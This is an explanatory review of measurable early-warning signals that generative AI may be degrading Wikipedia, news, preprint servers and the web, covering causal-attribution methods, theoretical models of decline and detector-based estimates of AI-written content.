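# Leading indicators that generative AI is eroding shared information infrastructure

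## What counts as erosion and what makes a signal an early warning

Shared information infrastructure is the set of public systems that many people rely on to find and check facts. It includes Wikipedia, web search engines, the news press, scientific journals, and the preprint servers where researchers post papers before review. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, now affects all of these. Developers trained large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, partly on text from encyclopedias, newspapers and journals. People now ask chatbots many questions they once took to those sources, and some of what they submit to those sources is chatbot output. Researchers, editors and governments want to know whether AI is eroding this infrastructure, and whether any measurable signal would show it early enough to act.

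### Infrastructure and erosion

Infrastructure here includes people as well as websites. The essay *Knowledge Infrastructures* (2021) uses a definition Paul Edwards wrote in 2010 with climate science in mind, "robust networks of people, artifacts, and institutions" that generate, share and maintain knowledge. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines the commons on the open web as both the collections and the volunteers, archivists and researchers who annotate, correct and update them. An encyclopedia can therefore decay with every page still online if nobody is left to fix the pages. Şimşek's *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a 2026 background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, argues that governments should treat the survival and variety of news outlets as public-interest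 infrastructure and not leave it to the market alone.

According to Pew Research Center, people viewed Wikipedia articles about 1.9 trillion times in a decade, or about 508 million times a day.

Such a system erodes when it becomes less accurate, less well maintained, less checkable or less trusted. "Less checkable" means that a reader can no longer trace a claim back to something that supports it, even if the claim is true. A fall in trust is itself damage only when the source still deserves belief. If a newspaper starts printing falsehoods and its readers leave, their distrust is a sound response to damage that has already happened.

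People can change how they get information without eroding the infrastructure that supplies it. Someone who asks a chatbot for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the right answer loses nothing by not opening an encyclopedia. Any loss comes later, if too few people are willing to maintain the encyclopedia. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) includes a sceptical version of this point. Workplace studies found that AI helped customer-support agents resolve problems faster and professionals write faster and better. If people use the time they save to work on harder problems, and publish what they find, the effect on public knowledge is ambiguous and could be positive. Noroozian and colleagues also list possible gains, including better catalogues for large digital collections and translations that open them to more readers. Yang, Casper and colleagues are far more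 worried in *AI Epistemic Risks* (2026), but they still hold that AI could improve how societies reason, though they do not expect this to happen by default.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions against treating the volume of AI-written material as a sufficient measure of harm, although volume is the easiest figure to put in a headline. The paper judges harm by the effect on how people coordinate and respond, which depends on audiences, distribution and checking. For example, a well-edited encyclopedia article that an LLM helped to draft adds to the volume but does no damage.

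### Four routes from AI to erosion

**Readers stop visiting sources.** Wikipedia draws its editors and donors from its readers, and news sites sell advertising and subscriptions to theirs. If an AI system delivers the content without the visit, the source loses the people and money that keep it going. Pew Research Center recounts that in October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, reported a fall of roughly 8% in human pageviews compared with the same months of 2024. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* reports that the Foundation attributes the fall to people getting Wikipedia's content from chatbots and from search engines that summarise it. The Foundation warned that fewer visits may bring fewer volunteers and donations, but this was a prediction, and it had measured only the fall in pageviews.

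**AI-generated text pollutes shared sources.** LLMs produce fluent prose at almost no cost, and some of it contains errors or invented sources. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites a 2024 study which found that more than 5% of new Wikipedia articles contained passages probably written by AI. That figure is now old, and it measures AI authorship, not how many of the passages were wrong. Noroozian and colleagues see the problem as the work of checking, because synthetic text looks careful and intentional even when its facts or sourcing are bad, and small communities, such as the editors of minority-language encyclopedias, have little time to check it. Pollution also happens without AI. By 2009, there were documented cases in which the press repeated invented facts from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia then cited the press as the source.

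**Submissions outpace verification capacity**, the amount of checking that editors, reviewers, moderators and readers can do in a given time. The preprint server arXiv relies on volunteer moderators. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On October 1, 2026, arXiv tightened its limit on how much each author may submit, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools. Singh, in *Epistemic Destabilization*, calls the general condition "epistemic inflation", an oversupply of claims relative to the capacity to verify them, and *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) has a similar entry called "epistemic flood". Even when the new papers are decent, checking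 them takes time that moderators could otherwise spend looking for fraudulent ones.

**People stop believing even good sources.** In January 2025 Apple suspended its AI-written summaries of news alerts after the BBC complained that they had put out false notifications under its name. Şimşek points out that audiences are liable to blame the news brand for such errors rather than the software that introduced them. Deliberate fakes, with cloned presenters' voices and counterfeit articles, exploit the same tendency. A reader who cannot tell a real BBC alert from a false one has some reason to discount both, so a newsroom can lose readers' trust without publishing anything false.

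The routes can reinforce one another. An encyclopedia that has lost a third of its editors is less able to remove bad text, and readers who find that text have less reason to return.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator of erosion changes before the harm occurs, early enough for people to act, while a lagging indicator changes only afterwards. Economists anticipate recessions with leading indicators such as new building permits, which tend to fall before construction does. Retractions of scientific papers are a lagging indicator. A retraction comes only after a journal has published the paper, someone has doubted it, and an editor has investigated, and by then other researchers may have built on it.

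Whether a measure leads or lags depends on the harm in question. A fall in visits to Wikipedia comes after people have taken up chatbots, but it would come before a shortage of editors if the Foundation's reasoning is right. That reasoning is hard to test. Economists can check their indicators against many past recessions and count the false alarms, but there is no record of a modern encyclopedia or scientific literature collapsing under AI. For now, the claim that a measure leads rests on an argument about how the harm would happen.

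Five tests help to sort useful signals from the rest.

1. *It moves before the harm.* There must also be time to respond. A warning that arrives a week before a volunteer community dissolves is of little use to anyone.

2. *It measures what it claims to measure.* Raw traffic to Wikipedia is a poor measure of readership because software reads it too: Pew Research Center puts views by crawlers, AI bots and other nonhuman agents at more than 88 billion in 2025. A site could lose readers while its total traffic rose.

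3. *It has a baseline*, meaning a level or trend from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A survey question that someone first asked in 2024 has none, however well it is worded.

4. *Someone can attribute it to AI.* Most of these systems were changing anyway. Young people were moving to video, advertising money was leaving newspapers, and paper mills (businesses that mass-produce bogus papers and sell the authorship) were at work before chatbots. Each of these is a confound, another cause that could produce the same trend without AI.

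5. *It keeps its meaning as models and behaviour change.* Stock phrases that gave away the chatbots of 2023 disappear once users learn to delete them, and a detector built for old models may miss new ones. Institutions also change the series by responding to it. Since October 2026, arXiv's monthly count has reflected its new limit as well as authors' output, although the limit has not yet turned the curve: Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts October's total at 42,000.

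The first test is somewhat in tension with the second. Signals near the start of a causal chain, such as visits or submissions, change early, but those changes may never lead to damage. A count of false statements in published articles measures the damage directly, but only after it has happened.

### Ways of attributing a trend to AI

An invented example shows how researchers try to separate AI's effect from other causes. In November 2022, volunteers at an encyclopedia of garden plants make 1,000 edits a month, 600 to pages on plant care and 400 to pages that record which plants survived the winter in each town. A year later, they make 700 a month. Researchers want to know how much of that 300-edit drop AI caused.

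One way to estimate AI's effect is to forecast from the old trend. The encyclopedia's monthly edits had been falling by about ten each month for years. At that rate, it would have had 880 monthly edits after twelve months, so 180 of the 300 lost edits are unexplained. This method is easy and needs only an old record, but it attributes to AI the effects of anything else that happened that year, such as a popular administrator's departure or a redesign that hid the edit button.

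Boboris gives 9,869 arXiv submissions for September 2016. The monthly count roughly doubled in the eight years to September 2024, then doubled again in the next two. At the earlier rate of growth, arXiv would have received about 24,700 submissions in September 2026, some 15,700 fewer than it did. Boboris writes that AI tools are helping to drive the rise, which doesn't mean they account for all 15,700. Three Septembers are also weak evidence of a trend, and ChatGPT was almost two years old by September 2024, so the earlier growth may already reflect some AI use.

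Measuring the **excess over a baseline** suits things that were rare before AI. Suppose the encyclopedia's editors run a detector, a program that estimates whether an LLM wrote a text. It flags 2% of the pages that volunteers created in 2021, when hardly any can have come from an LLM, and 9.8% of this year's. The 2% is roughly how often the detector mistakes human writing for an LLM's, and the excess of 7.8 percentage points needs a new explanation. This reasoning holds only if human writing has stayed the same. If gardeners have picked up chatbots' vocabulary in their own writing, the excess overstates AI authorship.

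A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of AI-written texts that it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of human texts that it correctly passes. If the encyclopedia's detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and an LLM wrote 100 of 1,000 new pages, the detector catches 80 of those and misses 20. It also wrongly flags 18 of the 900 human pages. The total flagged, 98, is close to the true 100 only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If an LLM wrote only ten of the 1,000 pages, the detector catches eight and wrongly flags about 20, so people wrote most of the pages it flags. Early warning has to work while the true share is still small, so a specificity that sounds excellent may not be good enough. Researchers who know both rates can correct the total, but they can't use it to tell which particular pages are AI-written. They also have to define "AI-generated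 text", since one study's definition may include a human draft that an LLM rewrote heavily and another's may not.

**Difference-in-differences** compares the change in the affected group with the change in a similar group that AI should have affected less. Chatbots can answer questions about plant care well, but not questions about last winter in a particular town. Edits to the care pages fell from 600 to 360, or 40%, while edits to the winter records fell from 400 to 340, or 15%. If the care pages had also fallen by 15%, they would have had 510 edits, so the estimate of AI's effect is 150 missing edits. Anything that affected the whole site equally, including the hidden edit button, drops out of the comparison. The method assumes that edits to both kinds of page would have changed by the same percentage without AI, and that AI didn't affect the winter records. If some volunteers gave up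 on the care pages because of AI and left the site, the winter records lost edits too, and 150 is too low.

Research cited by Noroozian and colleagues found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release relative to counterpart sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially or readily available. This comparison is much stronger evidence of ChatGPT's effect than a decline on Stack Overflow alone would be. It still assumes that nothing specific to Russia or China changed activity on their sites in the same months. If programmers there reached ChatGPT by other means, the true effect was larger than the estimate.

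If AI is the cause, there should be a **dose-response** relationship, with larger effects where exposure is greater. The care pages can be split into three equal groups by how well chatbots handle the subject. Edits fell by 55% on houseplants, where chatbots are nearly always right, by 40% on vegetables, and by 25% on rare alpine flowers, where they often make things up. A general decline is unlikely to produce a gradient like this, but the gradient isn't proof, because houseplants are also the most popular subject and their pages may have been closer to finished.

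Random assignment gives the strongest support for a causal claim, but it answers a narrow question. Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 gardeners and randomly chooses half to see an AI-written answer above their search results. Over a month, the half without the answers visits an online encyclopedia 1,000 times and the other half 600 times. Because the groups are large and were chosen at random, the AI answers almost certainly caused the gap. However, the experiment only measures visits during one month among people who agreed to take part. It doesn't show whether the encyclopedia will be short of editors in three years, and no researcher can randomly assign some encyclopedias to a world without chatbots.

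The methods fail for different reasons, so agreement between them matters more than the precision of any one. In the invented example, projecting the old trend gives 180 missing edits and comparing pages gives 150. An encyclopedia's managers could reasonably act on an estimate of about half of the drop, perhaps somewhat more.

### The Carnegie Endowment's work on measurement

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, asked a workshop of sixteen researchers and investigators how much of this work had been done. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, first reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on generative AI's harms to the information environment. Just over a third expressed the fear that AI would undermine democratic decision-making. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all with one-off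 surveys or experiments, for example on whether people can tell AI content from human content. Lai and colleagues doubt that such experiments are strong evidence on their own, because people form beliefs from many sources and through repeated exposure, which a laboratory does not reproduce. They call for observational data from the places where people encounter AI content.

The workshop produced four questions that a credible study must answer. How will it reliably detect AI content? What is the baseline? Is the system controlled, like a hospital or court that records what happens inside it, or sprawling, like a democracy? What else influences the system, and how will the study account for that?

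Most of the participants' scenarios concerned topics like scams, elections and medical care, but Lai and colleagues work through one about knowledge infrastructure, the fear that fabricated academic papers will erode what people know. Assessing this requires two baselines. The first is the rate of unreliable papers before AI, including both those that journals retracted and those that reviewers stopped. Researchers need this rate to show that bad papers have increased. Databases record the retractions, but editors and reviewers hold the records of rejections, so researchers would need their cooperation. The second baseline is how much people trusted scientific work before AI, which requires a survey repeated over years. Researchers need it to show that an increase in bad papers has changed what people believe.

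They conclude that researchers have a better chance of measuring AI's impact when its use is more direct and the change under study is more specific. The chance is lower when AI is one process among many in a complex system and that system acts on another. Their example is search results. To show that AI had degraded them, a researcher would need to know how the search engine selects and ranks pages and whether it uses generative AI itself. On this view, a preprint server or Wikipedia should be easier to study than search or the news as a whole, because they log every submission or edit.

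The demand for detection came up in six of the workshop's seven scenarios, but not every study of erosion needs it. Studies of pollution do, because they have to establish who or what wrote a text. A study of declining readership can do without it, as the Stack Overflow comparison did, if the researcher knows who had access to a chatbot.

A companion paper, *Assessing National Information Ecosystems* (Wanless, Lai and Hicks, 2025), looks for baseline measures equivalent to the temperatures and water levels that climate scientists track. It reports that nobody has found them yet. The project reviewed 133 existing indices, consulted 33 researchers from twenty countries, and coded 124 possible factors. It kept only the factors that were feasible to measure, repeatable, quantifiable and comparable across cultures, and grouped them into people (age, education, literacy), technologies (devices,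 services, outages) and outputs (advertising, content moderation, the availability and use of news).

The list largely omits accuracy, the most obvious thing that could erode in an information system, because Wanless and colleagues mostly avoid judging the substance of what people publish. Such judgements are hard to make at scale and easy to politicise, and avoiding them keeps the framework usable in many countries. They also leave open how much weight each factor should carry and which conditions make an information ecosystem healthy.

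They stress the shortage of data over time most. Most of what they found was one-off. For example, they found several projects that had mapped the closure and merger of news outlets, but could find none with data for tracking changes over the years in the countries they explored. A study that begins now cannot collect the missing data from before November 2022, so for that period researchers depend on records kept for other purposes, such as server logs, edit histories and monthly submission counts.

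## What theoretical models say should move first

Researchers have no past collapses to study, so they rely on models to predict the order of decline. In most of the models below, sources first receive fewer visits or more submissions, then lose money and volunteers, and the accuracy of their content changes last. The models differ on how long this takes, and in some of them a commonly used measure of a source's health improves during the decline.

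### News producers that lose their visitors

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, model a market in which news producers earn all their money from advertisers, who pay in proportion to the time readers spend with each producer. Producers can publish true or false news, and false news is cheaper to produce. Some readers recognise falsehoods and ignore them, while the rest cannot tell them from the truth. News also goes out of date, so producers must keep replacing it to maintain society's stock of current information.

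In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, search engines, social media and AI systems take a share λ of readers' time, and producers earn only from the remaining 1 − λ. AI increases λ. It also makes information easier to process and pass on, which lowers the cost of reporting but reduces the value of having a story first. AI makes falsehoods cheaper to produce relative to truth, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that it helps publishers disguise falsehoods more than it helps readers spot them.

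When every producer tells the truth, they create new information at the rate

[(1 − λ) × v/c]^(1/(ε − σ))

where v is the value of new information to readers, c is the cost of producing it, ε sets how steeply costs rise with output, and σ sets how much more time readers spend when there is more news. Both v and c depend on the existing stock. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that v/c is low when the stock is tiny, because nobody can report without background knowledge, and low again when the stock is huge, because readers need little more. The system can therefore settle at a healthy stock or at none.

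The paper's graphs use illustrative values, not estimates for any real market. Solving the equation with those values gives a stock that settles at about 6.2 units if intermediaries take 20% of readers' time, 5.0 at 40%, and 3.5 at 50%. At 51% there is no stable level above zero, and the stock falls to zero. An early loss of visits can therefore look harmless, even though the same loss later would cause the stock to run out.

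In this model, visits and revenue fall first, then the output of new reporting, then the stock of published reporting. Producers in the model adjust their output immediately, but real newsrooms have contracts and reserves, so the delay between falling visits and falling output should be longer. Readers are better off at first because AI gives them easier access to a stock that has not yet shrunk, so user satisfaction could peak in surveys just as reporting starts to decline. Rising accuracy in AI answers is also a bad sign for producers in the model, since errors are one reason people still check the original.

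Falsehoods appear only once they are cheap enough to produce relative to truth. If readers who can spot falsehoods and readers who can't value information equally, the false share of new output is 1 − [ω/(1 − ω) × θ/(1 − θ)]^(1/(1 − σ)), or zero when that is negative. ω is the share of readers who can spot falsehoods, and θ is the cost of a falsehood as a fraction of the cost of truth. If ω is 60% and σ is 0.5, producers still publish no falsehoods when θ falls from 50% to 40%. At 35%, about a third of new output is false, and at 30% it is 59%. A fall in the cost of a convincing fake would therefore give warning well before a count of fakes did.

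The paper's pessimistic results assume a world without adequate regulation. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet favour accountability for falsehoods, content moderation and stronger intellectual property rights, but they do not model any of them. In their equations, payments from AI firms to producers would offset a rise in λ, and liability for falsehoods would raise θ. With the illustrative values, payments that returned revenue to its level in the 40% case would restore a healthy stock only if they began before the stock fell below about 2.1 units. Below that level, the collapse would continue despite the payments.

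The result depends on several assumptions. The producers have no subscribers and no reputation to lose, so lying now does not hurt them later. AI firms make no choices, whereas a monopolist might keep its suppliers in business out of self-interest. Some earlier studies also found that news aggregators increased the overall demand for news, which could send producers more visitors. The core incentive problem was identified earlier and is better established than the predicted collapse. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that the work extends a paradox he published with Sanford Grossman in 1980: if market prices already reveal all available information, nobody has a reason to pay to collect it.

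Other economic models reach similar conclusions but contain no timetable. Zhang and Zhang (2025) also derive a polluted market in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, but they start from the assumption that AI replaces labour in low-quality work and only assists it in high-quality work. In *Market Design for AI* (2026), AI firms prefer representative data, so the market weakens incentives more for original creators than for run-of-the-mill ones. If that applies to news, the number of articles could hold steady while original reporting shrinks.

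### Readers, editors and stale articles

The Wikimedia Foundation described the link from readers to editors and donors as a "flywheel" before ChatGPT was released, according to *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020). *Death by AI* (Wagner and Jiang, 2025) argues that chatbots turn this cycle into a downward spiral, in which fewer readers lead to fewer new editors, articles go stale, and the encyclopedia loses value.

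Wagner and Jiang call the spiral inevitable but give no figure for the lag, which can be roughly estimated from editor turnover. Suppose an encyclopedia has 10,000 active editors, 20% of them leave each year, and 2,000 newcomers replace them. Readership then falls by a quarter, and recruitment falls with it to 1,500 a year. The encyclopedia has 9,500 editors after one year, 9,100 after two and 8,780 after three, and the total eventually levels off at 7,500. Recruitment drops at once, but the total takes about three years to fall halfway to that level. If only 10% of editors left each year, it would take more than six years. A count of first-time editors would give years more warning than a count of all active editors, and articles would go stale later still.

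However, Wagner and Jiang also expect existing editors to withdraw because they see less need for their work and more competition from AI. That could happen without any fall in readership, so edits might drop as early as visits do. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found clearer falls in views than in edits on the kinds of articles ChatGPT could replace. This fits the slower, recruitment-based account, but it would also happen if edits were harder to measure precisely.

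*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) models a feedback loop between people, an LLM and a shared archive. The LLM learns from the archive, and people learn from both. The model tracks the archive's size and quality, the skill of the LLM and of the people, and the number of questions people ask the LLM. Less skilled people ask more questions, and moderators let some of the answers into the archive. In one simulation, with lax moderation and heavy reliance on AI, a dip in human skill leads to a sharp increase in questions. The LLM's skill then rises, the archive grows, its quality falls, and human skill falls further.

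In these models, the larger an archive is, the more slowly its average quality changes. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million articles, 95% of them accurate, and starts adding 10,000 a month, of which only 70% are accurate. Overall accuracy falls by a quarter of a percentage point after one month and by less than three points after a year, although the accuracy of new articles fell by 25 points on the first day. Sampling new entries would therefore give an earlier warning than sampling the whole archive.

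Stricter moderation prevents collapse in another of Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations, but the human contribution rate in that run was also five times that of the run that collapsed, so moderation may not be the only cause. They also fitted the model to Wikipedia's monthly count of new pages. The estimated AI contribution rate rose from almost zero before ChatGPT to 0.96 afterwards, while the human rate fell from 0.70 to 0.22. This is weak evidence about AI because they did not detect any AI-generated text. They used Wikipedia's page views as a proxy for questions to an LLM, so the fitted model attributes growth in new pages to AI whenever it tracks page views rather than the number of active editors.

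### The stock of false findings

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply Little's law, a rule from the study of queues, to false findings in science. In the law's simplest form, the number of false findings in circulation equals the number that arrive each year times the average number of years before someone corrects them. They expect AI to speed up arrivals much more than corrections, because checking still needs independent data, independent teams and human scrutiny.

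Suppose a field publishes 100 false findings a year and corrects them after three years on average, so 300 are in circulation. AI then doubles the number published to 200 a year, and overloaded editors take four and a half years on average to correct them. The number in circulation would eventually reach 600 from the doubling alone, 450 from the slower corrections alone, and 900 from both together. The table assumes that every uncorrected finding has the same chance of correction at any moment.

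| Time | False findings in circulation | Corrections per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 300 | 100 |
| Just after it | 300 | 67 |
| 1 year later | 420 | 93 |
| 3 years later | 592 | 132 |
| 5 years later | 702 | 156 |
| Eventually | 900 | 200 |

Corrections fall by a third just as the inflow doubles. They take almost 16 months to regain their old level, and by then the number of false findings in circulation has risen by half. Someone who counted only retractions would think at first that the literature was getting cleaner. Time to correction would reveal the slowdown, but averaging it over retracted papers makes recent years look fast, because journals have so far retracted only the quick cases among papers from 2026. A better measure would run from the first complaint to the journal's decision and include complaints still open.

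*An index to quantify scientific debt* (2026) estimates that retraction takes well over two years on average in the journals it covers, and that cutting this to one year would reduce its index of false knowledge by more than three quarters. Part of that reduction comes from the index's weighting, which counts a retraction after 24 months four times as heavily as one after 12. By Little's law, halving the delay would only halve the number of papers awaiting retraction.

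Slower correction may sometimes leave fewer people misinformed in the end. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) discusses a model in which news of a retraction spreads only among people who already believe the false finding. Delaying the retraction lets the finding reach more people, who can then spread the retraction, so fewer people end up believing the finding. But more people believe it in the meantime, and they may act on it.

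A false finding can also produce others. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes AI research systems that retrieve old positive results without the failed replications, then cite one another's output as if it were independent evidence. If each uncorrected false finding in the example led to another every ten years, the number of uncorrected false findings would level off at about 1,640 instead of 900. At that rate, it would grow without limit if correction took ten years on average. To measure persistence, *When Generated Information Returns* (2026) counts an error as surviving in a later article only if the article contains the complete false claim and does not reject it.

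### Model collapse

Model collapse is the decline of AI models that learn from other models' output. The rarest information disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a particular village festival, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts that the last one produced. The first batch has a 37% chance of omitting the festival, in which case the next model cannot learn about it. By the fifth batch, the chance that the festival has disappeared is about 73%, while a fact that appears in half of the texts is almost certain to remain.

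Shumailov and colleagues made the effect famous in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output until the text degenerated. The decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original data. The same year, Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models avoided collapse when each generation's synthetic text was added to the human text instead of replacing it. In the example, keeping the original 1,000 texts prevents the festival from disappearing.

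The 2024 result is therefore a warning about discarding human data, which developers can avoid doing. However, old data can't supply new facts. An archive from 2022 preserves the festival but not the result of last month's election, which somebody has to report before a model can learn it.

Model collapse is also a poor early warning of decline in the sources themselves. In one of Nettasinghe and Zhao's simulations, an LLM trained heavily on user feedback keeps gaining skill while the quality of the archive falls, so better models are not evidence that an encyclopedia is healthy.

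### Slow recovery before a tipping point

Ecologists have a theory of warning signs for systems that change abruptly. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser for years, then turn murky and stay murky after the fertiliser stops. Scheffer and colleagues explained in 2009 that such a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the threshold. Because each disturbance lingers, successive readings become more alike (rising autocorrelation), and the disturbances add up to wider swings (rising variance).

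If half of any departure from normal remains a month later, the correlation between one month's value and the next month's is 0.5. If nine tenths remains, the correlation is 0.9, the variance is about four times as large, and a disturbance takes 6.6 months to halve instead of one.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model has a threshold of this kind. With their illustrative values, the stock of information takes 0.8 time periods to recover most of the way from a small shock when readers spend 20% of their time with intermediaries. It takes 1.3 periods at 40% and 13 at 50%, just short of collapse. Slower recovery is therefore a warning sign, but most of the slowing happens close to the collapse.

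The theory fits actual knowledge systems poorly. It requires pressure to build slowly compared with the system's recovery, but people took up chatbots within a few years, and a population of editors can take longer than that to adjust. It also requires long records. With 24 monthly readings, an estimate of autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.2, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance.

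False alarms are also likely. Any steady decline makes successive readings alike unless researchers remove the trend correctly, and an election or a wave of bots can widen the swings in traffic even when no tipping point is near. A sudden shock, such as the closure of a major news archive, may give no warning. Nobody has established that these systems have tipping points, and they may just get gradually worse.

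Researchers could still measure recovery directly after a known disturbance, for example by timing how long moderators take to clear the backlog from a surge of submissions. A period without failures would not be reassuring in itself. In *Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026), people judge the risk of an AI failure by how often they have seen one, so each calm period makes them rely on AI more and practise their own checking less. If they start with an estimate of 20% and lower it by a tenth each period, it falls to 7% after ten calm periods, while the true risk rises. Meng acknowledges that people who understood this process would not necessarily lower their estimates. But where people don't understand it, lost skill stays hidden until the AI fails, so researchers would learn more from testing people with planted errors than from routine records.

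### A proposal for measuring collapse

Singh's paper, which appeared at the 2025 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), tries to turn ideas like these into measurements. It proposes four signals of collapse:

- Output grows faster than the capacity to check it for several periods in a row.
- Writing becomes less varied, and separate collections of text share more stock phrases.
- Reviewers' workload exceeds a threshold set from past records.
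- Authors increasingly reuse arguments and citations that they cannot trace to a real source.

Singh analysed no data but does specify what would refute the paper, which is unusual in this literature. Singh asks researchers to set their thresholds in advance and run the same tests on text that AI cannot have affected. Singh also acknowledges that other shocks can look like a shortage of checking capacity and that measures of variety may detect only changes in style.

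The first signal has a basic flaw because it compares growth rates and ignores levels. A journal might be able to review 300 papers a month but receive only 100. If submissions grow by ten a month and capacity by five, the signal would give a warning within a year, although the journal would have enough reviewers for more than three. If another journal can review 300 papers a month but receives 400, and neither number changes, the signal gives no warning while the backlog grows by 100 papers a month. The size and age of the backlog would be better measures. One suggested proxy for capacity, the ratio of editors to submissions, also falls automatically when submissions rise, so using it would count the same increase twice.

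The workload threshold would produce regular false alarms. Singh suggests setting it from the historical median and interquartile range (the width of the middle half of past values). If the threshold is the median plus one interquartile range, and past values follow a bell curve, about 9% of ordinary periods will exceed it. A journal that checks every quarter would then get a false alarm roughly once every three years.

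Untraceable citations are the most promising of the four, because an auditor can check whether each cited work exists. They come later in the chain than a surge in submissions, since the bad references are already in the manuscript. But if auditors check manuscripts before publication, editors can still remove those references before anyone else cites them.

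## Counts of AI-written text on the web

AI-generated text has to enter shared sources before it can degrade them, so the amount of that text should be an early indicator. Researchers measure it by running detectors over archives of the public web. Four large counts from 2026 put the AI share between 10% and 50%. The estimates differ mostly because researchers counted different pages and ran the detectors on different parts of each page.

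### Four counts

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) drew the sample for Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month. They picked 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. However, only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages may not be typical of new pages.

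Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, also used Common Crawl, but sampled 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words) contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined only new web pages, using 33 monthly samples from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine that covered August 2022 to May 2025. A page counted as new in the month the Archive first saved it. By mid-2025, an AI-text detector classified about 35% of new English pages as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

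*AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing agency Graphite, covers 55,400 English articles dated January 2020 to March 2026 and excludes other kinds of pages, such as shop pages and company home pages. AI had written most of the text in 35.9% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release, 48% after two years, and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. Even this highest count is far below a 2022 estimate by the police agency Europol that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026 (Axios, *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, 2025).

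| Study | Pages that qualify | Text the detector read | Detector | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | Whole page | Open Pangram | 10% (July 2026) |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with 500 characters of main text | Main text | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 23.6% (August 2026) |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages with a paragraph of 100 words | Longest paragraph | Pangram v3 | 35% (mid-2025) |
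| Graphite | New English articles of 100 words | Whole article | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 50% (early 2026) |

All four studies rely at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Pangram gave the Dolezal and Visokay teams free use of its software, and both teams state that it had no say in their research. The two 35% figures match partly by chance. Dolezal's figure covers pages that were new in spring 2025, while Pew's covers pages dated November 2022 or later that were still online in July 2026.

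### Correcting for detector errors

A detector catches some AI texts and wrongly flags some human ones, so the share it flags is

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

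In the earlier garden encyclopedia example, the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, and it flagged 9.8% of new pages. The formula gives 0.078/0.78, or 10%, which was the true share.

Pew's results for .com pages show what the correction does to real data. Open Pangram flagged about 1.1% of these pages before ChatGPT's release. If people wrote all of them, the specificity is 98.9%. In early 2026, it flagged 9.35%. Pew's data can't supply the sensitivity, because nobody knows which recent pages AI wrote, so it has to come from a test on texts of known origin. Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 72% on RAID, a public collection of texts mostly from the AI models of around 2023. With that figure, the true share is

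(0.0935 + 0.989 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.989 − 1) = 0.0825 / 0.709 = 11.6%

The result would be 8.3% if the detector caught every AI text, and 16.9% if it caught only half. The 72% is a stand-in because Pew used a different cutoff for flagging a page. In Pangram's own test, Open Pangram made no errors on 2,046 AI texts and 2,038 human ones. Visokay and colleagues exclude results like this from their estimate of sensitivity because Pangram had trained the model on texts from the same collection.

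Sensitivity also changes over time. When Pangram released version 3.3 of its commercial detector, it acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. A company can retrain its detector after each new model, but a researcher who uses one fixed version for a whole time series may miss a growing share of AI text, and the estimated growth in AI text will be too low. If people start to write more like chatbots, specificity falls and the estimate will be too high.

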